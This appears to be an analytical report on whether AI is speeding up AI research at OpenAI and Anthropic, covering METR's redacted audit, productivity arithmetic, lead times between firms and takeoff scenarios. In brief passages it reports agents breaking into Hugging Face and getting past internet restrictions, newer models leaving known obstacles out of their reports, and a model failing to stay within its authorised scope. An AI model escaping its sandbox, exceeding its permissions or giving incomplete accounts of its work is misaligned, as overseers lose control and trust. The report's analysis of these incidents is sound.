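OpenAI's usage figures have grown faster than its success rates. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objected to an earlier figure of this kind, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human one, because OpenAI hadn't shown that 3.1 times the running time produced 3.1 times the science. Agent-workday totals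 include time spent on approaches that fail.

Better evidence of a real saving comes from OpenAI's internal help desk. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical support, and one team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments, apparently because agents fix many of the problems. Researchers who run experiments were also each running more of them in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company had far more computing power by then, so the increase isn't due to agents alone.

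### Where the ideas came from

OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. According to Infobae, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

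These recollections come from a few people, who may remember their own ideas more easily than a tool's suggestions. But the recollections are consistent with the usage data from earlier in the year, when high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what agents wrote, and with the tests in which agents ran experiments competently but chose badly between approaches. One pretraining researcher thought people still had better judgment about which ideas to pursue, but had no confidence that this would last.

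### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI also rates its models for "AI self-improvement", one of three kinds of dangerous capability that it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. None of its GPT-5.6 models reached the level it calls High, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a safety report that OpenAI published in July 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the rating from the model's system card. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released at the same time, did not reach High.

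The card describes five tests. In one, the model gets the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment and must find the cause. In another, it must write a small program that runs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing program does. The other three involve training a small language model more quickly, improving an already trained model, and competing on machine-learning problems with known answers. Mowshowitz was struck by a large jump on the small-language-model test, but he doesn't think the five tests give a full picture on their own.

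All of these tasks have a score or a known answer, and agents already do best at such work. The rating therefore adds little to what is known about a company's research as a whole, and it doesn't measure speed. According to the same card, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work, which would give the people working with them more to check. OpenAI also says that "fully autonomous" self-improvement isn't happening today, in a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

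### More activity, but how much more progress?

Even if these figures are all accurate, the models have improved much more slowly than activity has grown. OpenAI keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. The two aren't really comparable, because OpenAI says its models score higher on its own version than on the original. If they were, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast, during a period in which agents went from occasional use to working several days for every day a human works.

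This is a good reason not to treat agent-hours as progress, but it doesn't show that agents contribute little. Most of the growth came after May, and a method that a researcher tested in October can't have improved a model released in September. Without the agents, progress might also have slowed as ideas got harder to find. The effect should be easier to see in models released in 2027.

OpenAI also held back some of its own research over the summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra again, and within a week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59%. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Total activity hardly changed, even though work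 on the most capable model slowed sharply. Measures of activity can therefore miss a slowdown as well as exaggerate a speedup.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell the coding agents whose benefits they are measuring, so a claim that AI makes their own engineers several times as productive is also an advertisement. When Anthropic published its figures in June, it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion (Fortune, 2026) and arguing that the world should be able to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI's September figures appeared alongside a call from its chief scientist for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, which Kahn (2026) described in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Fast progress makes a company look more valuable to investors and makes the case for new rules more urgent.

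But companies have reasons to give low figures too. Anthropic had to argue in its risk report that its models could not yet automate research, and counting the missing answer as a "no" helped that argument. Anthropic also treats a twofold speedup of its overall research as a threshold for concern, so an estimate just below 2 is more convenient than one just above. OpenAI gave its model a High rating even though, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), that rating led it to add monitoring and safeguards.

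The most credible of these claims are those that don't help the company's argument, such as the 25% success rate on serving code or the statement that nearly all the main ideas still came from people. Broad estimates of productivity are the least credible, because they depend on what employees imagine their work would be like without AI, and both companies chose which results to publish. Neither has released the data on working time, code quality and research spending that an outsider would need to repeat the calculation.

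## An outside audit of Anthropic's speed, August to October 2026

Anthropic has let one outside organisation examine the internal data behind claims like these. METR, the non-profit that ran the programmer trials, worked at the company for eleven weeks and published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. No other study has measured a single leading AI company's speed as directly. METR thinks Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. Readers must take much of the reasoning on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

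### Eleven weeks of access

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and what might prevent further speedup. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews, which covered a broad range of subjects but not the most sensitive ones.

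Anthropic also shared a lot of data. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, code output, and spending on AI agents over time. METR also saw staff surveys, documents about research that AI had done autonomously, and information on which employees were behind particular advances. The benchmark scores are especially useful because they measure the models directly, without requiring an estimate of how much progress a line of code represents.

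METR depended on Anthropic for all of this. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring this kind of acceleration collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models and free usage, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

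METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes the result somewhat more credible. METR reasoned that because ideas get harder to find and progress depends partly on growing computing power, a clear speedup would probably require a large increase in some other input. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule of thumb relates researchers' speed to research speed, had expected a speedup factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

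### Two years of progress in one

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR also describes this as about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as Anthropic made between October 2023 and October 2025.

Accounts of the assessment give different ranges for the acceleration, because METR published several that cover different kinds of uncertainty:

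| Range | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval around the AECI estimate of 1.9 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates from AECI under other choices of analysis |
| 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not surprise METR, given all the evidence it saw |

The last range goes with METR's overall judgment that the factor is about 2. Most of the project's staff share that judgment, but they disagreed among themselves and remain very uncertain. The confidence interval alone makes the result look more certain than it is, because it excludes a factor of 1 (no acceleration), while at least one of the alternative analyses comes close to 1.

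### What the unreleased models add

METR could include models that the public has never used. Anthropic gave it scores for three recent ones under code names. According to The Indian Express, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October.

Later models help to distinguish a single jump from a faster rate. Suppose a firm used to gain one index point a month, and in April 2026 it releases a model 11 points better than its best model in October 2025. It might have gained six points at the old pace and five from a one-off breakthrough, or it might have gained 1.9 points a month since October, which comes to 11.4. These two explanations are almost impossible to tell apart in April. Six months later, the total gain would be 17 points under the first explanation and almost 23 under the second.

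Anthropic's public models left roughly this ambiguity, because they showed a jump at Claude Mythos Preview but no other obvious change of pace. The unreleased models fit the faster rate better. In September, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9, because it included data from newer, unreleased models.

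Those three figures cover much the same year with progressively more data, so the differences between them don't mean that Anthropic sped up within a few weeks. Adding a few models moved the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, and adding a few more could move it again.

An analyst also has to date internal models the same way as public ones. A model that gains 22.8 points in 12 months implies a rate of 1.9 points a month. If the company waits two more months to release it and the analyst uses the release date, the rate is 1.6. Mixing release dates for old models with training dates for new ones would therefore show some acceleration even if the rate of progress hadn't changed.

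### Compared with whom, and since when?

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, the competitors' scores would be somewhat inflated, and 1.9 would be the better guide to Anthropic's real progress.

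If the recent rate were the same in both calculations, the earlier rate would have to be about 36% higher in the second to bring the factor down to 1.4. METR lists an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

The baseline period also includes the arrival of reasoning models. On Epoch AI's index, progress ran at about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and has run at 14 since September 2024. A firm that followed those two rates would have averaged about 11.5 points a year between March 2024 and October 2025. If it continued at 14 points, it would show an acceleration by a factor of 1.2, although its pace had not changed for two years. This rough calculation describes the industry rather than Anthropic, but it shows how a baseline alone can produce a modest speedup.

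METR's estimate can now be checked against one public model, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four days after the assessment. The model scored about half a year ahead of the industry's trend. If Anthropic was exactly on that trend in October 2025, it has since made about 18 or 19 months of industry progress in 12 or 13 months, a factor of about 1.5. The error margin on the model's score equals two or three months of progress, so the result doesn't rule out 1.9, but it fits the lower estimate slightly better.

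Benchmark progress may also be a poor guide to other work. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks because AECI concentrates on answers that are easy to check. It is less sure about progress on broader and vaguer tasks, where agents did badly in controlled tests. But METR also saw evidence that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, so the index may understate progress as well as overstate it.

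### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so most of the extra progress presumably came from better methods and data.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, a factor of 2 means one extra year of progress per calendar year, and AI accounts for 0.8 of that extra year. Without AI, Anthropic would then make about 1.2 years of progress per calendar year. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

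AI's share has grown over time, and other causes probably played a large part when progress picked up in late 2025, so the same percentage wouldn't apply to the whole year. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. METR (2026) had already warned in its May review that Anthropic's case for low risk overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

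METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data that might stop progress over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of a significant one. If this is right, it weakens the argument that a shortage of experiment compute will soon hold back a company with plenty of AI labour. But METR's understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail, and it has little confidence in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so nobody else can judge how close any of the limits might be.

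### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

Her argument starts from the two sources of effective compute, software progress and growth in training compute. If each has supplied half of past progress, and only software has sped up, then:

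overall pace = ½ × software speed + ½ × 1

For overall progress to be twice as fast, software progress has to be three times as fast. If software supplied two-thirds of past progress, software progress would have to be only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Like Davidson and Houlden, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so the speed of software progress is the square root of their product. If experiment compute grows only at its usual pace, doubling that speed takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra therefore estimates that AI had to make researchers about four to nine times as productive to double overall progress at the start.

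By now AI probably has to do more than that. Faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. Anthropic used to keep up by hiring people and buying chips, but now AI has to make up for the added difficulty. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the necessary uplift may be around 10, though it could easily be much more or less.

She compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. This would be far better than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

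Cotra's arithmetic is sound, but it magnifies any error in METR's estimate. The following table applies the same two steps to other values within METR's ranges, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find:

| Overall acceleration | Software speed needed | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 1.3 | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 1.4 | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 1.9 | 2.8× | 7.8× |
| 2 | 3× | 9× |
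| 3 | 5× | 25× |

METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration factor of 1.3 or 3, but the researcher uplifts these imply differ almost tenfold. The implied uplift also depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI accounts for only 80% of a doubling, it has to make software progress 2.6 times as fast rather than three times, and the increase in labour needed drops from a factor of 9 to 6.8.

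The assumption of equal weights also hides the dispute over whether labour can replace experiments. Cotra's square root corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1. At 0.7, tripling the speed of software progress would take about 26 times as much labour. At 0.5 it would be impossible, because even unlimited labour would only double that speed, which limits the overall pace to 1.5. The strictest forms of the computing-power objection are therefore hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate, though not with the 1.4 it got from all developers' models. They could also hold if Anthropic's experiment compute had grown unusually fast, because METR's confident statement is about training compute.

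Kwa's estimates from Anthropic's code output also suggest a smaller acceleration. An uplift of 3, near the top of the range that seems to fit the code figures, would make software progress 1.7 times as fast and overall progress almost 1.4 times as fast. But Kwa counted only help with coding, and his data ended in June, before Anthropic finished training any of the three new internal models. Researchers may have become much more productive since then.

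### What the staff polls can add

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them even more than Cotra's calculation requires. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Under the same assumptions, a 12-fold uplift would make software progress about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.2 times as fast. A sixfold uplift would make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Cotra finds that her estimate matches the polls surprisingly well.

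METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. A few very high answers can also pull up the average. If nine people say 5 and one says 75, the average is 12.

The polls and the benchmark estimate aren't entirely separate evidence. METR lists interviews and surveys among the findings consistent with a doubling, so it knew what staff believed when it formed its overall judgment. The agreement between the polls and the estimate would be more persuasive if METR's own trials hadn't found that skilled programmers thought they were faster when they were slower. The rise from six to 12 may be more informative than either number, since people who overestimate a tool might do so by a similar amount each time. But different people may have answered the two polls, and expectations could also have risen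 at a company where people talk a lot about acceleration.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that wasn't already public. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

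Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential details that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

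His second reason is plausible, because describing what made Anthropic faster could greatly help a competitor. The reason is also convenient for a company that wants to protect its lead. An outsider can't tell how many of the redactions serve each purpose. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. Outsiders can compare the AECI result with public benchmark scores, even if they can't repeat METR's calculation. They have almost no evidence for checking the claims that AI caused most of the acceleration and that no bottleneck is near. The missing evidence is also inconclusive. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together.

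METR has also looked at what it can learn without a company's private data. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented results from METR's tests of public models. They concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Such tests are easier for others to examine, but they can't cover models a company hasn't released.

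### The August risk report and the twofold threshold

In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but less than twofold. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

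METR used numbers in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". That seems right. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty, and readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to 2.

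The same gap matters for Anthropic's safety rules. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra's summary, the version in force since July sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic must observe or expect overall capability progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

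Anthropic said in its share-offering filing, published in the same week as METR's assessment, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's estimate of about 2, with most of the acceleration due to AI, does seem to meet both conditions.

The match is less exact than it looks, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would be about 1.6 by the policy's standard. But the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic only expects, so the company would meet the condition if it were at 1.6 and confidently expected to reach 2.

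On the day METR's report came out, McCandlish said that many of its conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against the policy. The analysis would be most useful if it gave both the present rate and the fastest earlier rate, since the threshold depends on both.

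### Why a doubled speed may not sustain itself

A factor of 2 means that Anthropic is moving faster than before. It doesn't show that each improvement now leads to a larger one, or that progress would keep speeding up without more staff and chips. Anthropic has kept adding both, so METR did not observe whether the acceleration could sustain itself.

Even holding the new pace could be difficult. Suppose that software efficiency and research input both used to triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. Tripling the speed of software progress would mean a 27-fold efficiency gain each year, and sustaining that would eventually require research input to grow 27-fold a year too. If hiring and chip purchases still tripled research input each year, AI would have to multiply it by a further nine each year. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving, they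 would stay that productive, but the firm's progress would gradually fall back towards its old rate.

A single year of data can't show whether the pace is rising or falling. Suppose three firms that used to gain 10 index points a year have each just gained 20. The first moved at twice its old pace all year, the second sped up steadily from 1.5 to 2.5 times its old pace, and the third slowed steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 times. If these trends continue, the firms will gain 20, 30 and 10 points respectively the next year.

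METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently increased further, and it thinks there is a significant risk of faster acceleration because it found no clear bottleneck. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important advances in training by itself, but that development could still speed up further by default. Scores from Anthropic's next few internal models would help test this if METR or another outsider can see them and Anthropic also discloses how much its staff and computing power grew in the meantime.

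## Whether one firm's gains stay inside it

Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence, saying the details could help other AI developers go faster. A company may pull ahead of its competitors if it can keep such details secret, but leaks will help them keep up. Robin Hanson expected leaks to keep growth widely shared. So far the leading firms have stayed close together, at least in the models they release.

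### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

Firms hold the lead for longer than single models do, because a firm often beats its own record. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before the company's o1 overtook it, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, however small. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains less than two points in seven weeks. That is within the error margin on one model's score, so some changes of leader are noise.

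The contest was just as close in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released three Gemini 4 models between the 10th and the 18th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Nobody can develop a leading model in ten days, so the three firms must have been working in parallel for months, without needing to see each other's finished models first.

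### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and many of the best ones come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI measured how far open models trailed the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date when the top model at the time was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six when they required the open model to have the higher score.

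Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones and, on cyber tasks alone, open models with closed ones. The cyber figure, from October 2026, is the newest and appears in Epoch's *Leading AI companies*.

| Followers | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
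| Open-weight models on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

The four-month figure seems to understate the gap slightly. The open models were eight points behind on average, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. They also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models. Second Thoughts puts the gap for Chinese models at around eight months in real use. DeepSeek described its V4 model as three to six months behind, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

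### A leader at twice the old speed

A rival can stay the same number of calendar months behind a leader while the gap in ability grows. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, then advances at twice the old rate for a year while the rival keeps the old rate. Measured in months of progress at the old rate, the leader gains 24 and the rival gains 12, so the lead grows from four to 16. If half of the leader's extra 12 months leaks to the rival, the rival gains 18 and the lead grows only to 10.

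| Share of the extra gain that leaks | Rival's progress in the year | Final lead, in old-rate progress | Final lag, by the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| Half | 18 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| Two-thirds | 20 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| All | 24 months | 4 months | 2 months |

The last column shows how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level, which is roughly how Epoch measures the open-weight lag. If the leaders had doubled their speed and the followers had stayed four months behind, the followers would have achieved two-thirds of the extra gain, but the gap in ability would still have doubled.

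Anthropic's recent record is a poor test of whether one firm's gains stay inside it because the company started from behind. In November 2025 its best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored almost four points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch's index. A year later, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beat OpenAI's record by five points. Anthropic gained about nine points relative to its rivals, but more than a third of that gain only brought it level with them.

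Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, suggested that Anthropic might just have been catching up. His other main explanation was an unusually big training run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and was probably a much larger model. METR later concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration over the year, which counts against the training-run explanation but not against catching up.

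### How discoveries get out

Of the ways a firm's advances reach its competitors, publication is the easiest to stop. The leading American companies now rarely publish their important methods, according to Second Thoughts, while Chinese companies still describe many of theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore read DeepSeek's papers while revealing little of their own work. Bell Labs taught its competitors to make transistors partly because the government was suing its parent company, and no AI company has faced the same pressure to share.

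It is much harder to stop knowledge from leaving with staff. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally doesn't let employers bar people from joining a competitor. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages to join Meta. In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored about the same on Epoch's index as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had four months earlier. The new staff may have helped a lot, but Meta was also spending heavily on chips. A company can limit what any one employee knows, but its researchers then learn less from one another.

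Competitors can also learn from a released model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. American officials accuse Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, of distilling American models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside the company knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ideas.

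Competitors can learn from a model what is possible, even without access to its answers. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1-preview from users, but DeepSeek's R1 reached one benchmark threshold only 4.3 months after o1-preview did, according to *How far behind are open models?* That analysis measures how long an open model takes to reach a score that a closed model reached first. The method slightly favours whichever side runs more tests, because the first model to pass a threshold often does so partly by luck.

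A company that sells its coding agent loses part of its research advantage, because rivals can use the agent too. Engineers at Google DeepMind reportedly preferred Claude to Google's tools, and several threatened to leave if they had to switch. If Claude makes Anthropic's researchers faster, it presumably makes Google's faster too. Anthropic can prevent this by keeping its best model for its own staff, as it largely did with Mythos in the spring of 2026, but then it gives up sales that would help pay for chips.

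Withholding Mythos didn't keep Anthropic far ahead for long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month Anthropic announced Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model on individual cyber tasks, and it seemed only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a full attack. OpenAI could hardly have copied Mythos in a few weeks without access to it. Although secrecy slows imitation, it doesn't stop a competitor already working on the same thing.

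When a supplier such as Nvidia makes a faster chip, every customer that can buy it benefits. Five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they rent much of it to AI developers. An AI company can't keep chip improvements from its rivals unless it designs its own chips, as Google does. But sharing a supplier doesn't necessarily spread a company's training methods to its competitors.

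### One firm's share of the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the AI computing power operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The table combines Epoch's later estimates for five companies with its rough worldwide total, equivalent to 16 million H100 chips in operation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Share of the world total |
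|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 4% |

The order at the top is uncertain, because Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. For its world total, Epoch assumes that chips start work about three months after they are sold. If they take six months, the total falls to 12 million and each company's share rises by a third, which brings the five companies' combined share from 38% to about half. Much of the rest runs services such as recommendations and image generation, or serves smaller AI companies.

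The leading firms' share of the world's computing power is growing. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, they will have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they could expand only about as fast as the world produces chips.

### Can a gradual takeoff have one winner?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019) that one project could come to dominate the world even without a sudden jump in AI. "Decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to make that possible. Kokotajlo reasoned from history that a side with technology decades ahead of its opponents' could often overpower them, while a lead of a few months made very little difference. But if technology advances ten times as fast, a one-year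 lead is worth ten years of earlier progress. A project with an ordinary lead might therefore be able to dominate just by keeping that lead as progress sped up.

The leading firm's advantage could grow even if its rivals automated their research too. Suppose a rival follows exactly the leader's path, four months later, and automates its research just as well. Once both are moving at ten times the old pace, four months of progress equals 40 months at the old rate. Automation has kept the rival's lag at four months, but the gap in ability has grown tenfold.

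The gap between the leading firm and a rival will stay small only if the rival learns from the leader or the leader slows down as improvements get harder to find. Copying might also speed up, since AI systems doing research could study a competitor's product and reproduce it much faster than people can. That would help rivals most if the leader sells its best models, because they would have much less to study if it kept those models for internal use.

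*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of an effort to map disagreements about advanced AI, lists conditions that favour one leading AI project or many. A sudden jump in ability favours one, because one project makes the jump before the others. High fixed costs also keep the number of leading projects small, and only about five companies have been able to pay for a leading model so far. Projects are more likely to remain similar in ability if their AIs can easily trade what they have learned. Even an intelligence explosion could produce no single leader if all the projects accelerated together.

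The other reply to Kokotajlo is that followers can buy computing power on the market. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

But that deal moved chips from a company that had fallen behind to one near the front. A leader whose AI does twice as much useful work per chip can afford to pay up to twice as much for each one. Todd expects the price of computing to move towards the value of the work AI can do with it. Rents for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A market in computing power might therefore widen a lead, unless the followers have other sources of money, as Google and Meta do.

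Some followers can't buy enough chips at any price. According to comments leaked from an investor meeting, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, put the number of Huawei 950 chips required for a frontier model at 200,000, of which Huawei could supply only 16,000. American export controls restrict DeepSeek's access to Nvidia's best chips.

Even so, extra chips seem to give a smaller lead than one might expect. According to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, the United States has about ten times China's AI computing power and a lead of about seven months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, ten times the computing power with equally good software would give a lead of about a year. Chinese companies may have made up some of the difference by imitation or by using their chips better. The comparison is rough, because a country's total doesn't determine how much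 computing power any one company uses for a training run.

The decisive lead that Kokotajlo describes therefore seems possible, but only if the leading firm stays months ahead while progress accelerates greatly. Today's leading firms are often only weeks apart, and they keep overtaking one another.

### Firms that choose to slow down

A leading firm may also choose to go slower than it could. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then began a broader pause in September 2026 after an agent got past its internet restrictions. It stopped other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised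 scope in tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

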